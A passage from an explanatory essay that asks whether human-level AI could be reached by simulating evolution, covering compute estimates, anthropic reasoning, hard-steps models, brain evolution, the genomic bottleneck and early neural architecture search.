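The best-known estimate of the total is lower. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines used six "biological anchors", each a guess at how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The evolution anchor assumes that training such an AI would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Sempere quotes the calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps $10^4$ FLOP/s, and that $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform $10^{25}$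 FLOP/s, or $10^{41}$ FLOP over $10^{16}$ seconds.

Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons. A nematode has only about 300 neurons, so Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count is about 30 times larger than Cotra's. They also allow about 30 times as much arithmetic per neuron and run the process for three times as long. These differences multiply to give the factor of about 3,000, though none of the choices behind them is clearly wrong.

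Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, based their estimate on energy instead. The researcher Ege Erdil had estimated that the sunlight reaching Earth could power about $10^{45}$ FLOP at the theoretical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt expected living things to fall far short of that limit. They got $6\times10^{40}$ FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain and $2\times10^{40}$ using that of the whole human body, and adopted the second figure as their upper bound. This is close to Cotra's figure, which is mildly reassuring because their method doesn't depend on counting worms. But the result depends heavily on how much of the energy one includes. A brain performs perhaps $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 20 watts, and at that rate all the sunlight that struck Earth in a billion years would power more than $10^{47}$ FLOP.

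Sempere objects that Cotra counted only the neurons. Neurons respond to an environment, so a rerun of evolution has to simulate the environment too, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board. The extra computation depends on how detailed the simulated world must be. The video game Minecraft needs roughly $5\times10^{11}$ FLOP/s. Running one copy for $10^{16}$ seconds would add $5\times10^{27}$ FLOP, which is negligible beside $10^{41}$. However, one game world could not hold $10^{21}$ animals, and if each animal needed its own copy, the total would rise to $5\times10^{48}$ FLOP. At the extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt list an estimate of $10^{60}$ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

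Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. They think a simpler, artificial world could reward abstract reasoning more directly, and that testing an organism's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. If they are right, the environment might add little to the computation required, but nobody knows how simple such a world could be.

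Today's training runs are tiny by comparison. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6 times a year. Leading companies seldom publish figures for their newest models, but at that rate the largest run of 2026 would use about $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP.

| Estimate | Total | Rate needed to finish in one year |
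|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units (corrected low end) | $3\times10^{41}$ FLOP | $10^{34}$ FLOP/s |
| Simple neurons | $3\times10^{44}$ FLOP | $10^{37}$ FLOP/s |
| Highly detailed neurons (high end) | $3\times10^{51}$ FLOP | $10^{44}$ FLOP/s |
| Cotra's nematode-like ancestors | $10^{41}$ FLOP | $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP/s |
| Sunlight at the human body's efficiency | $2\times10^{40}$ FLOP | $6\times10^{32}$ FLOP/s |
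| Largest training run of 2026 (extrapolated) | $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP | $6\times10^{18}$ FLOP/s |

Cotra's total is about 500 trillion times the size of that training run. If training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, they would reach that total in about 26 years, but chips, money and electricity may well run short first.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, because she saw it as a cautious upper bound. Her central forecast for transformative AI fell in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this now looks about twenty years too late, and attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. The evolution anchor did little harm, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. (The article gives that anchor as $10^{45}$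 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was $10^{41}$.)

If Chen, Belkin and colleagues are right that current language models have human-level intelligence, then training produced it with a tiny fraction of the computation that Cotra attributes to evolution. This comparison makes training look more efficient than it was, because the models learned from text written by humans, whose minds had already evolved.

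### How much of the cost was waste?

Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection is an inefficient method for producing intelligence:

- It doesn't select for intelligence as such. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and these costs can outweigh the benefits.
- In very dangerous surroundings, animals die before a better ability to learn can pay off.
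- Much selection goes into traits that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it cannot use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.
- A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could notice this and change course, or set a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests.

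An engineer could avoid all of these, but Shulman and Bostrom say the saving might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders would cut the requirement from $10^{37}$ FLOP/s to $10^{32}$, and a saving of 10 would cut it to $10^{27}$, both far beyond any existing computer. A saving of 25 would cut it to $10^{12}$, which one graphics card can exceed. Whether the argument from evolutionary algorithms succeeds therefore depends on the size of the saving, which nobody can estimate.

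Nobody knows what share of past selection improved intelligence, and some of the apparent waste may have been useful. Contests between predators and prey, for instance, may have favoured better brains as well as faster legs. Shulman and Bostrom also mention the computer scientist Eric Baum's argument that evolution made progress relevant to AI before neurons existed, by organising the genome in a way that made later search easier. An engineer who started with neurons would need a substitute for that work. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that clever search probably cannot save enough computation to rescue this version of the argument, which leaves the argument from problem difficulty.

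### Observation selection effects

Premise 2 infers from a single success on Earth that evolving intelligence is not extremely hard. Shulman shows the flaw in this by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were absurdly hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that sonar is not that hard to evolve. But every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to observe.

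Suppose, for example, that a billion planets have life and that two hypotheses about how easily intelligence evolves seem equally likely at first. If it evolves easily, it appears on one of these planets in ten, which makes 100 million civilisations. If it is hard to evolve, it appears on one in a million, which makes 1,000. Someone who treated Earth as a random planet with life would conclude that our existence favours the easy hypothesis by 100,000 to one.

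Philosophers have proposed two main principles for reasoning about such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers in their reference class, the group to which they compare themselves. Let the reference class be the members of evolved civilisations. On either hypothesis, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the probability of that observation is 1 in both cases:

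$$P(\text{easy}\mid\text{we evolved})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times1}=0.5$$

Our existence tells us nothing, and the two hypotheses remain equally likely.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that people should take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If all civilisations are equally populous, each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to its number of civilisations:

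$$P(\text{easy}\mid\text{we evolved})=\frac{0.5\times10^{8}}{0.5\times10^{8}+0.5\times10^{3}}\approx0.99999$$

This restores the 100,000 to one.

Shulman gives a simple argument for SIA. A radio show flips a coin, then calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads and a hundred if tails. Anyone who gets a call has good reason to suspect tails. The objection is that SIA can overwhelm almost any other evidence. Shulman and Bostrom consider the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Even if all other evidence favoured that hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still reject it with near certainty. They must also be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if they gave this any chance to begin with.

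SIA makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely rare. It does not imply that intelligence is as common as possible, because humans appeared late in Earth's history and we see no aliens. SSA allows extreme rarity, but its results depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one.

The choice between these principles also affects how much compute is needed. If the hard hypothesis in the example were true, an engineer would have to rerun Earth's history about a million times for each success, which would raise Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP to $10^{47}$. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to this size among the criticisms of the anchor. Under Shulman and Bostrom's much harder hypothesis, no conceivable computer would be enough.

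### Birds, octopuses and convergence

Someone who accepts SSA but not SIA needs evidence that a selection effect alone could not have produced. The effect guarantees only that observers find one intelligent lineage on their planet, their own. Suppose half of all civilisations would find clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life if intelligence were easy to evolve, but only one in a hundred would if it were hard. Finding such animals would then raise the probability of the easy hypothesis from 50% to 98%.

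Complex learning and tool use have evolved more than once from an ancestor with a very primitive nervous system. That ancestor, a tiny worm-like animal, was the last one shared by humans and octopuses and lived at least 560 million years ago. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived about 300 million years ago. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus encounters a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. After long and fruitless probing, the octopus comes out of its den, wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

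All these animals could still share the same early luck. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, and that first design may have been unusually easy to extend. Eyes, for comparison, developed in many lineages with very different anatomy, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

Biologists have debated for decades whether birds and mammals inherited their similar sensory circuits from a common ancestor. These circuits are in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the layered neocortex. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares chicks, geckos and mice. Its preprint reports that the neurons in corresponding circuits form at different times and in different brain regions, and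 that the excitatory neurons diverge early in their patterns of gene activity. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the work, concluded that "evolution has found multiple solutions for building complex brains" (quoted in Labroots, 2025).

However, not all the components were new. Labroots, drawing on this study and another 2025 paper in *Science* by Zaremba and colleagues, reports that some bird neurons resemble mammalian ones, for example in the hippocampus. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* summarises recent work as showing that birds, reptiles and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, while the excitatory neurons of the pallium have diverged. Jiménez, Moreno-Cerdá and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles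 reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, found that turtles and geckos mostly vary a shared set of genetic programs, and note that biologists still disagree about which parts of the pallium correspond across species. The evidence for separate origins is therefore stronger for whole circuits than for their cells.

These different routes can lead to very similar results. In crows, some neurons in a region called the NCL fire when the bird reports seeing a faint signal, whether or not a signal was there. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) treats this region as the functional counterpart of the mammalian prefrontal cortex, although its cells form clusters rather than layers. Both regions are also densely connected hubs that link more specialised areas. If this is right, layered cortex isn't the only arrangement that can support flexible behaviour, which would help anyone searching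 for a design.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject how most researchers describe such cases. In their view, biologists start from human abilities such as planning and self-control, look for lesser versions in other species, and treat the body as a nuisance to control for. They argue that thinking cannot be separated from sensing and moving. In one classic test, infants have to find a hidden object after it moves to a new place. Babies who usually fail have succeeded when researchers attached weights to their arms. The weights shouldn't matter if the test measured only a concept stored in the brain.

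Octopuses are Barton and Barrett's main example. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm keeps exploring. Octopuses are also mostly solitary and short-lived, unlike large-brained vertebrates. Barton and Barrett accept that octopuses behave intelligently, but similar behaviour does not show that similar processes produced it.

This objection weakens the evolutionary argument less than it first seems to. An engineer does not need octopuses and humans to think alike, because if very different mechanisms can solve new problems, a search may have more designs to find. But the argument requires at least one of those designs to extend to human-level abilities, and an octopus may be no closer to that than a chess program, which beats people at one game with methods that don't carry over to other tasks. Barton and Barrett's case against ranking species on a single scale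 of intelligence makes it harder to treat the octopus as a step on the way to a human.

No other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence, though several might be expected to have done so if the last step were easy. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to get there may prevent others from following, since humans took the niche of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions, including those of all other hominids. Convergent evolution therefore provides little evidence about how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's, and the remaining evidence comes from timing.

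### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime to appear. On the estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use, it took more than four billion years, and the planet will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If the typical time were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck.

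The same model also limits how much luck there could have been. Suppose that intelligence requires $n$ "hard steps" in a fixed order, each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period $T$. The chance of completing all of them by time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among the planets that succeed before time runs out, the share that succeed by time $t$ is

$$P(\text{finished by }t\mid\text{finished by }T)=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}.$$

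Earth will stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so 80% of its habitable time had passed when humans appeared. If evolving intelligent life takes three hard steps, 51% of the planets where it evolves would get there at least this early. The share falls to 21% with seven steps and about 1% with twenty. The evidence therefore fits a handful of hard steps well, but not dozens.

The economist Robin Hanson explains the model with locks. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, and we hear only about the successes. In those cases, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours and one that normally takes a million years would both open after about 12 to 18 minutes on average, because any slower attempt would have failed. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly across Earth's history, however difficult they are. The human and chimpanzee lines separated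 about six million years ago, and the time since then is roughly a thousandth of the habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has occurred in that time.

It matters to an engineer which steps in evolution were hard. The first cell and the first multicellular animal may have required enormous luck, but someone who already has computers doesn't need either. That leaves Shulman with three main possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once nervous systems exist, the first brains happened to be unusually easy to extend, or one hard step separates animals like crows and octopuses from people. The second could be difficult to detect, because if some nervous system evolves quickly on most planets but is usually a dead end, the few planets where it isn't will still have an ordinary-looking history.

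Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright challenged the whole model in *Science Advances* in 2025. They argue that changes in the planet, more than biological luck, determined when humans could appear. Complex animals, for example, could not evolve until the air held enough oxygen, and may then have evolved fairly predictably. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, if the other lineages died out or the first one left no room for rivals. This is still a hypothesis, and traces of those lost lineages would support it.

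If Mills and colleagues are right, Carter's coincidence is no longer evidence that intelligence is rare, which strengthens the case for premise 2. But the limit on the number of hard steps becomes less reliable, because the formula assumes that a step can happen at any time once the previous one is complete. Their account also does not reduce the compute needed to rerun evolution, because much of the wait for intelligence came before the first neurons, and the estimates of what brains computed already exclude that period.

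## The genome and the brain: what evolution specified and what it left to learning

However much computation evolution used, almost everything it passes on about how to build a brain has to fit into a genome. The genome's size therefore limits how much of a mind's design evolution could have specified in advance.

### Too little room for a wiring list

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with brains.

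The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion connections, or synapses. It takes about 33 bits to pick out one neuron among 10 billion. A list that gave only the target of each synapse, without its strength, would need

$$10^{14}\times33\approx3.3\times10^{15}\ \text{bits},\qquad\frac{3.3\times10^{15}}{6\times10^{9}}\approx550{,}000.$$

The list is about 550,000 times too long for the genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, likewise put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude and call it the genomic bottleneck. Simple animals don't face it. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

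Describing a large number of synapses does not always take much information. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a regular grid of any size, even one with 100 trillion synapses. Growing nerve fibres do follow rules, such as growing towards cells with particular molecules on their surface. The arithmetic therefore shows that the genome cannot list every connection, but it could still contain a set of rules for making them. It is less obvious that short rules can produce a circuit for a specific skill, such as a spider's ability to build a web.

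### A small network that generates a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. A large network, which stands for the brain, performs a task. Much smaller networks, which stand for the genome, generate the large network's weights.

In the first test, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits. It had about 636,000 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. Each neuron got a ten-bit label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags of real neurons. For each pair of connected neurons, a small network took both labels as input and output the weight between them. Together, the small networks had only 1,973 adjustable numbers, a 322-fold compression.

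Training repeated three steps 500 times:

1. Train the large network briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. They are too small to memorise the weights, so they have to find regularities.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the generated ones, and start again.

At the end, a large network with freshly generated weights recognised 94% of new digits before any training of its own. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary fully trained network reached 98%. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the skill depended on which connection had which weight.

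The method also worked on harder tasks. At 92-fold compression, a nine-layer network that sorts colour photographs into ten categories scored 76% before any training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. Another network played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the first round, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

The researchers had hoped that compression would keep what is general and discard what is specific to one task, but the results were mixed. Weights generated for digits were a slightly worse starting point for recognising clothes than random weights. Weights generated for photographs helped with house numbers as much as a direct copy of the trained weights did, although the copy contained 92 times as many numbers as the compressed form. The benefit came from the early layers. With only the first layer generated, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2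 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when that layer was copied directly. Generating only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to run. With ordinary training, it often learned to tumble on its head or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. When the weights of its network were generated, it ran normally. After the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the networks with generated weights did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed ones. However, the compression was only about fivefold.

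The experiment shows that a short description can contain a specific skill, but it does not show that evolution could find such a description. Step 2 writes what the large network has learned back into its "genome", which animals cannot do, and gradient descent guides both loops. People also chose the number and type of layers, so the small networks did not have to encode them. Even the highest compression is far below 550,000-fold. Larger networks may allow more compression, because the labels grow very slowly as neurons are added, and 10 billion neurons would need labels of only 34 binary digits. Nobody knows whether such a compact generator could produce a useful brain.

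### How much a layout can do by itself

Shuvaev and colleagues fixed the network's layout and compressed its weights. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, instead searched for layouts that work with almost no information in the weights.

Their search starts with tiny networks that have few connections. The program gives every connection in a network the same weight, runs the task, and repeats this with six different values between −2 and 2. It ranks the networks mainly by average score, with a preference for fewer connections. It then makes random changes to the best ones, such as adding a neuron or a connection. Because the search never trains weights, each trial takes little computation.

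Gaier and Ha compared the best layouts with hand-designed networks on three control tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task and layout | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole, searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swinging up a pole, hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking on two legs, searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
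| Walking on two legs, hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car racing, searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car racing, hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

With all their weights set to a single well-chosen number, the layouts found by search scored roughly 70 to 80% as high as they did after training. The hand-designed networks scored almost nothing under the same condition. The layouts found by search also classified about 92% of handwritten digits correctly without any weight training.

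"Weight agnostic" is a slight exaggeration, since the networks fail when each connection gets its own random weight. The weights need to be consistent, especially in sign. The racing network also relied on a separately trained network that reduced each image to 16 numbers. After full training, the hand-designed networks did slightly better on two of the three tasks, so the innate head start did not lead to greater final skill. Shuvaev and colleagues found something similar on photographs, where compression gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster afterward.

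### Wiring, size or reward

Biologists and AI researchers disagree about which part of the human mind owes most to the genome. Anthony Zador, who co-led the bottleneck experiment, emphasises innate wiring. Whales can swim soon after birth, and young monkeys fear snakes. An animal with such abilities is more likely to survive its first dangerous weeks than one that has to learn everything. In a simple model by Shuvaev and colleagues, where survival depends on performance at a task, animals with innate skill replace pure learners within several dozen generations. But the model doesn't explain why many mammals, especially humans, are helpless for so long after birth.

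A second view is that evolution mainly enlarged an existing general learning system. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. In rodents, brain mass grows much faster than the number of neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates the two grow roughly in proportion, and humans fit this pattern, which suggests that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. Total size is not enough, though. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and its cortex has fewer than ours.

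The genomic bottleneck hardly restricts enlarging the brain, because repeating a circuit takes few new genetic instructions. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone compared this to the code for a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which is hardly longer for eight layers than for three. He made the comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

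Marblestone suspects that evolution's main contribution was the reward signals that determine what the brain learns. He builds on a theory by Steven Byrnes, which he describes in an essay for Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out with little useful content and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards. On this theory, humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because they have different rewards, even though their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

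People also react to things the genome could not have anticipated, such as the disapproval of a famous scientist. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that brain circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. Suppose a person innately flinches from small, dark things that move fast. A Thought Assessor learns which activity in the cortex tends to come before a flinch. This includes the activity for the concept "spider", so eventually the word alone can make the person uneasy. The genome only has to specify a crude detector and a way to learn from it.

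Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory predicts the most hardwiring. These regions also control hunger, temperature and hormones, so they might need many cell types even if they did little to train the cortex. Marblestone also cites songbirds, which provide more direct support. As a young bird practises, dopamine neurons signal how close each note came to its memory of an older bird's song, so its brain computes rewards from something it has learned. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from validated.

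These accounts are compatible, since a brain needs some wiring, enough neurons and something to learn from, but their relative importance matters to an engineer. If size was decisive, scaling up a decent learner may be enough. If rewards were decisive, searching over network layouts targets the wrong thing. If innate wiring was decisive, engineers may have a great deal to discover, although a machine would not need all of it, such as the wiring that makes monkeys fear snakes.

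### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

The same disagreement affects which part of AI people compare to evolution. In an October 2025 essay reposted by MarketNews, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Karpathy gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. It cannot have learned this by trial and error, so evolution must have given it a good starting point. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can get a starting point by training a model on internet text.

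Dwarkesh Patel objected, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that evolution gives us a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The genome's small capacity supports his point, and pretraining has no comparable bottleneck. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 190 times as much as the human genome can hold.

Karpathy replied that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and creates internal procedures for solving problems and for learning from examples in a prompt. Only the procedures resemble what Patel thinks evolution provided. Karpathy suspects that models rely too heavily on the knowledge, and he would like to remove much of it, leaving a "cognitive core". Pretraining, like evolution, therefore provides a starting point for later learning, but the two starting points contain different things.

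*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) instead likens the genome to the code that engineers write to train a network. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained network's behaviour. One commenter suggested also including evolution, as the competition between pieces of code in industry and research. This is close to Hannun's idea of the research community as a slow outer loop.

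### Byrnes's three ingredients and the replies

Byrnes defines the analogy between evolution and AI development by three ingredients:

- **Outer and inner:** people write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
- **Outer as lead designer:** the outer algorithm does the real design work, and people don't understand how the result works.
- **Inner as AGI:** the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer one.

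Evolution and the brain have all three features, since people can answer a hard question without any further evolution. Byrnes predicts that AGI development won't have all three, though he finds any two plausible. If the outer algorithm isn't the lead designer, the result is something like architecture search, which adjusts settings within a human design. If the inner algorithm isn't self-sufficient, the result is a system that keeps learning as it works, as people do.

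Byrnes argues that automated design suits algorithms that are quick to run and extremely complicated. An image classifier runs quickly but has to capture countless details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but it rests on a few general principles that people can work out and write down. As far as Byrnes knew in 2021, people had invented every successful learning algorithm.

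Commenters replied that GPT-3 could already read an article and answer questions about it, so gradient descent had produced a model that learns by a method nobody designed. Byrnes answered that this kind of learning is too limited, because the model keeps what it has read only in temporary signals and not in its weights. He thinks learning a subject such as linear algebra, where each concept builds on earlier ones, requires lasting changes to the weights. One commenter suggested an external memory instead, but Byrnes doubted it could organise knowledge well enough to make it easy to find and use.

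They agreed that much depends on whether an AGI must be able to change its own weights after training. Some later evidence favours the commenters, since GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without changing its weights. But mastering a short game is much easier than learning a profession over several years.

Byrnes's next argument is about time. If every candidate has to build up its understanding of the world from scratch, one trial will probably take weeks or months. Programmers wouldn't wait through thousands of such trials. They would inspect each result, work out what went wrong and fix it. An outer loop with so few trials gains perhaps dozens of bits of information, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent a new way of learning. (Programs that search for learning rules put this claim to a direct test.)

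Candidates in the search could save time by inheriting knowledge from earlier ones. Byrnes argues that people would then have to design the store for this knowledge, which would determine much of how the system works. A commenter proposed letting the search copy pieces of a trained brain into the next candidate. Byrnes thought it would be hard for the search to separate what a candidate had learned from the machinery that does the learning.

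The outer algorithm might instead produce a system that already has broad knowledge and can also keep learning without limit. Byrnes considers this the weakest point in his case. He doubts it mainly because he thinks the two goals compete. A system that already contains the knowledge in a textbook has no need to learn from it, so training may reward knowledge at the expense of learning. Today's language models come closest to such a system, and Karpathy's complaint that they rely too heavily on stored knowledge is consistent with this concern.

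Finally, Byrnes expected a mind found by search to run slowly. To sort a list, for example, a neural network has to imitate sorting through multiplication, although the chip could sort directly. Byrnes expected this to slow the system by orders of magnitude. A commenter expected a slowdown of much less than a factor of ten, since engineers can choose a network that suits their hardware. Neither had measurements. Language agents avoid some of the problem by calling ordinary software for tasks like sorting.

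The same commenter thought the weak progress of automated search up to 2021 meant that a fully automated approach would need more computation, but not that it was impossible. The commenter raised their rough estimate from $10^{28}$ to $10^{33}$ operations, still far below Cotra's estimate of $10^{41}$ for evolution.

### What each generation lost

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, emphasises that most of what an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies. Selection then makes a small change to the genome, and the next generation starts learning again. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update in that time.

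Culture lets people keep some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computation into one large training run and keep its weights, instead of throwing away the results of millions of tiny runs. Pope therefore sees no similar store of wasted learning that could suddenly make AI much more capable.

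Many other animals also learn by imitating their parents, so the contrast with humans is not absolute. It is also unclear whether humans became more capable because they could pass on more knowledge or because they had more knowledge worth passing on. But culture changes what evolution is evidence for, because an educated adult, the usual standard for AGI, is the product of both a genome and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Evolution did not have to put that knowledge into the genome, and language models get much of it directly from text.

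Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts of AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope replies in a comment that the causes matter more than the resemblance. He also rejects treating programmers as the counterpart of evolution, because programmers choose training methods for very different reasons.

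Pope does accept some lessons from the brain itself. People learn from far less data than GPT-4 did, so he infers that there must be some design that can. But a human brain starts with whatever the genome supplies, so this does not show that a learner without such a start could learn from as little data.

Byrnes has since offered a version of the analogy that keeps part of both views. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes it as a story in which a designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years. This version would fit an AI that people set up and leave to learn by itself for a long time, but not one whose developers keep intervening.

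### Does a small genome make the design easy to find?

A human brain grows from at most 750 megabytes of inherited instructions, which is evidence that nobody has to specify a mind synapse by synapse. But the genome's length depends on the living cell that interprets it, and a body and a womb supply much else that a developing brain needs, so the genome's size doesn't show that the design of a general mind is short or easy to find. An engineer might have to replace some of what the cell, body and womb provide, or might find that a programming language can express the useful parts more briefly.

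Even a very short design can be hard to find. Byrnes guesses that describing how the regions of the cortex connect might take hundreds of bits or a few thousand. A design of 1,000 bits is one of about $10^{301}$ possibilities, far too many to search by guessing. Search works only if nearly right designs do better than completely wrong ones, so that it can improve them step by step. Evolution had some help of this kind, because even a poor learner could have an advantage over an animal that learned nothing. Nobody knows whether a series of small improvements can lead from an arbitrary starting point to a human-like mind.

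The transformer's basic code, for example, is short, but researchers did not come up with it until 2017, after decades of work on neural networks.

Each trial also takes a lot of compute. If a brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, 20 years of learning take about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The compute used by the largest training run of 2026, extrapolated to be $2\times10^{26}$ FLOP, would cover about 300 such trials. If each trial gives only a pass or a fail, it yields at most one bit of information, so all 300 trials would yield at most 300 bits.

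A more detailed score would provide more information, and a search could save computation by stopping unpromising candidates early. Gaier and Ha reduced the computation each trial needed by leaving out learning, but a search for a better learner has to let its candidates learn. It also has to score them late enough for that learning to show, since a test of what newborns can do in their first week would favor zebras over humans.

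## Neural architecture search from 2016 to 2021

In neural architecture search (NAS), each candidate has to learn only one narrow task, so it avoids the long trials that a search for a general learner would need. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers used NAS mostly to design image classifiers. Some of the layouts their programs found beat the best hand-designed ones, but in later experiments researchers traced much of this success to how people had chosen the set of layouts to search.

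### Search space, search strategy and performance estimate

A NAS method has three parts. The search space is the set of layouts that the program can propose. The search strategy determines which layouts the program tries, and the performance estimate is the score it gives each one.

Search spaces grow very quickly. If a network has 20 layers and each can be one of five types, there are $5^{20}$, or about $9.5\times10^{13}$, possible designs. At an hour each, testing all of them on one GPU (a graphics processor) would take about 11 billion years. Connections make the space larger still. One search space from 2018 had 12 layers, six possible operations in each, and a free choice of which earlier layers feed into which later ones. There are 66 pairs of layers to connect or leave unconnected, so the total is

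$$6^{12}\times2^{66}\approx1.6\times10^{29}.$$

A search can therefore test only a tiny sample, and each test has to use little computation. The most reliable test is to train a candidate fully and measure its accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training. A program can save time by training the candidate briefly, training a smaller version, or reusing weights from other candidates, but it may then rank the candidates in the wrong order.

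### A network that designs networks

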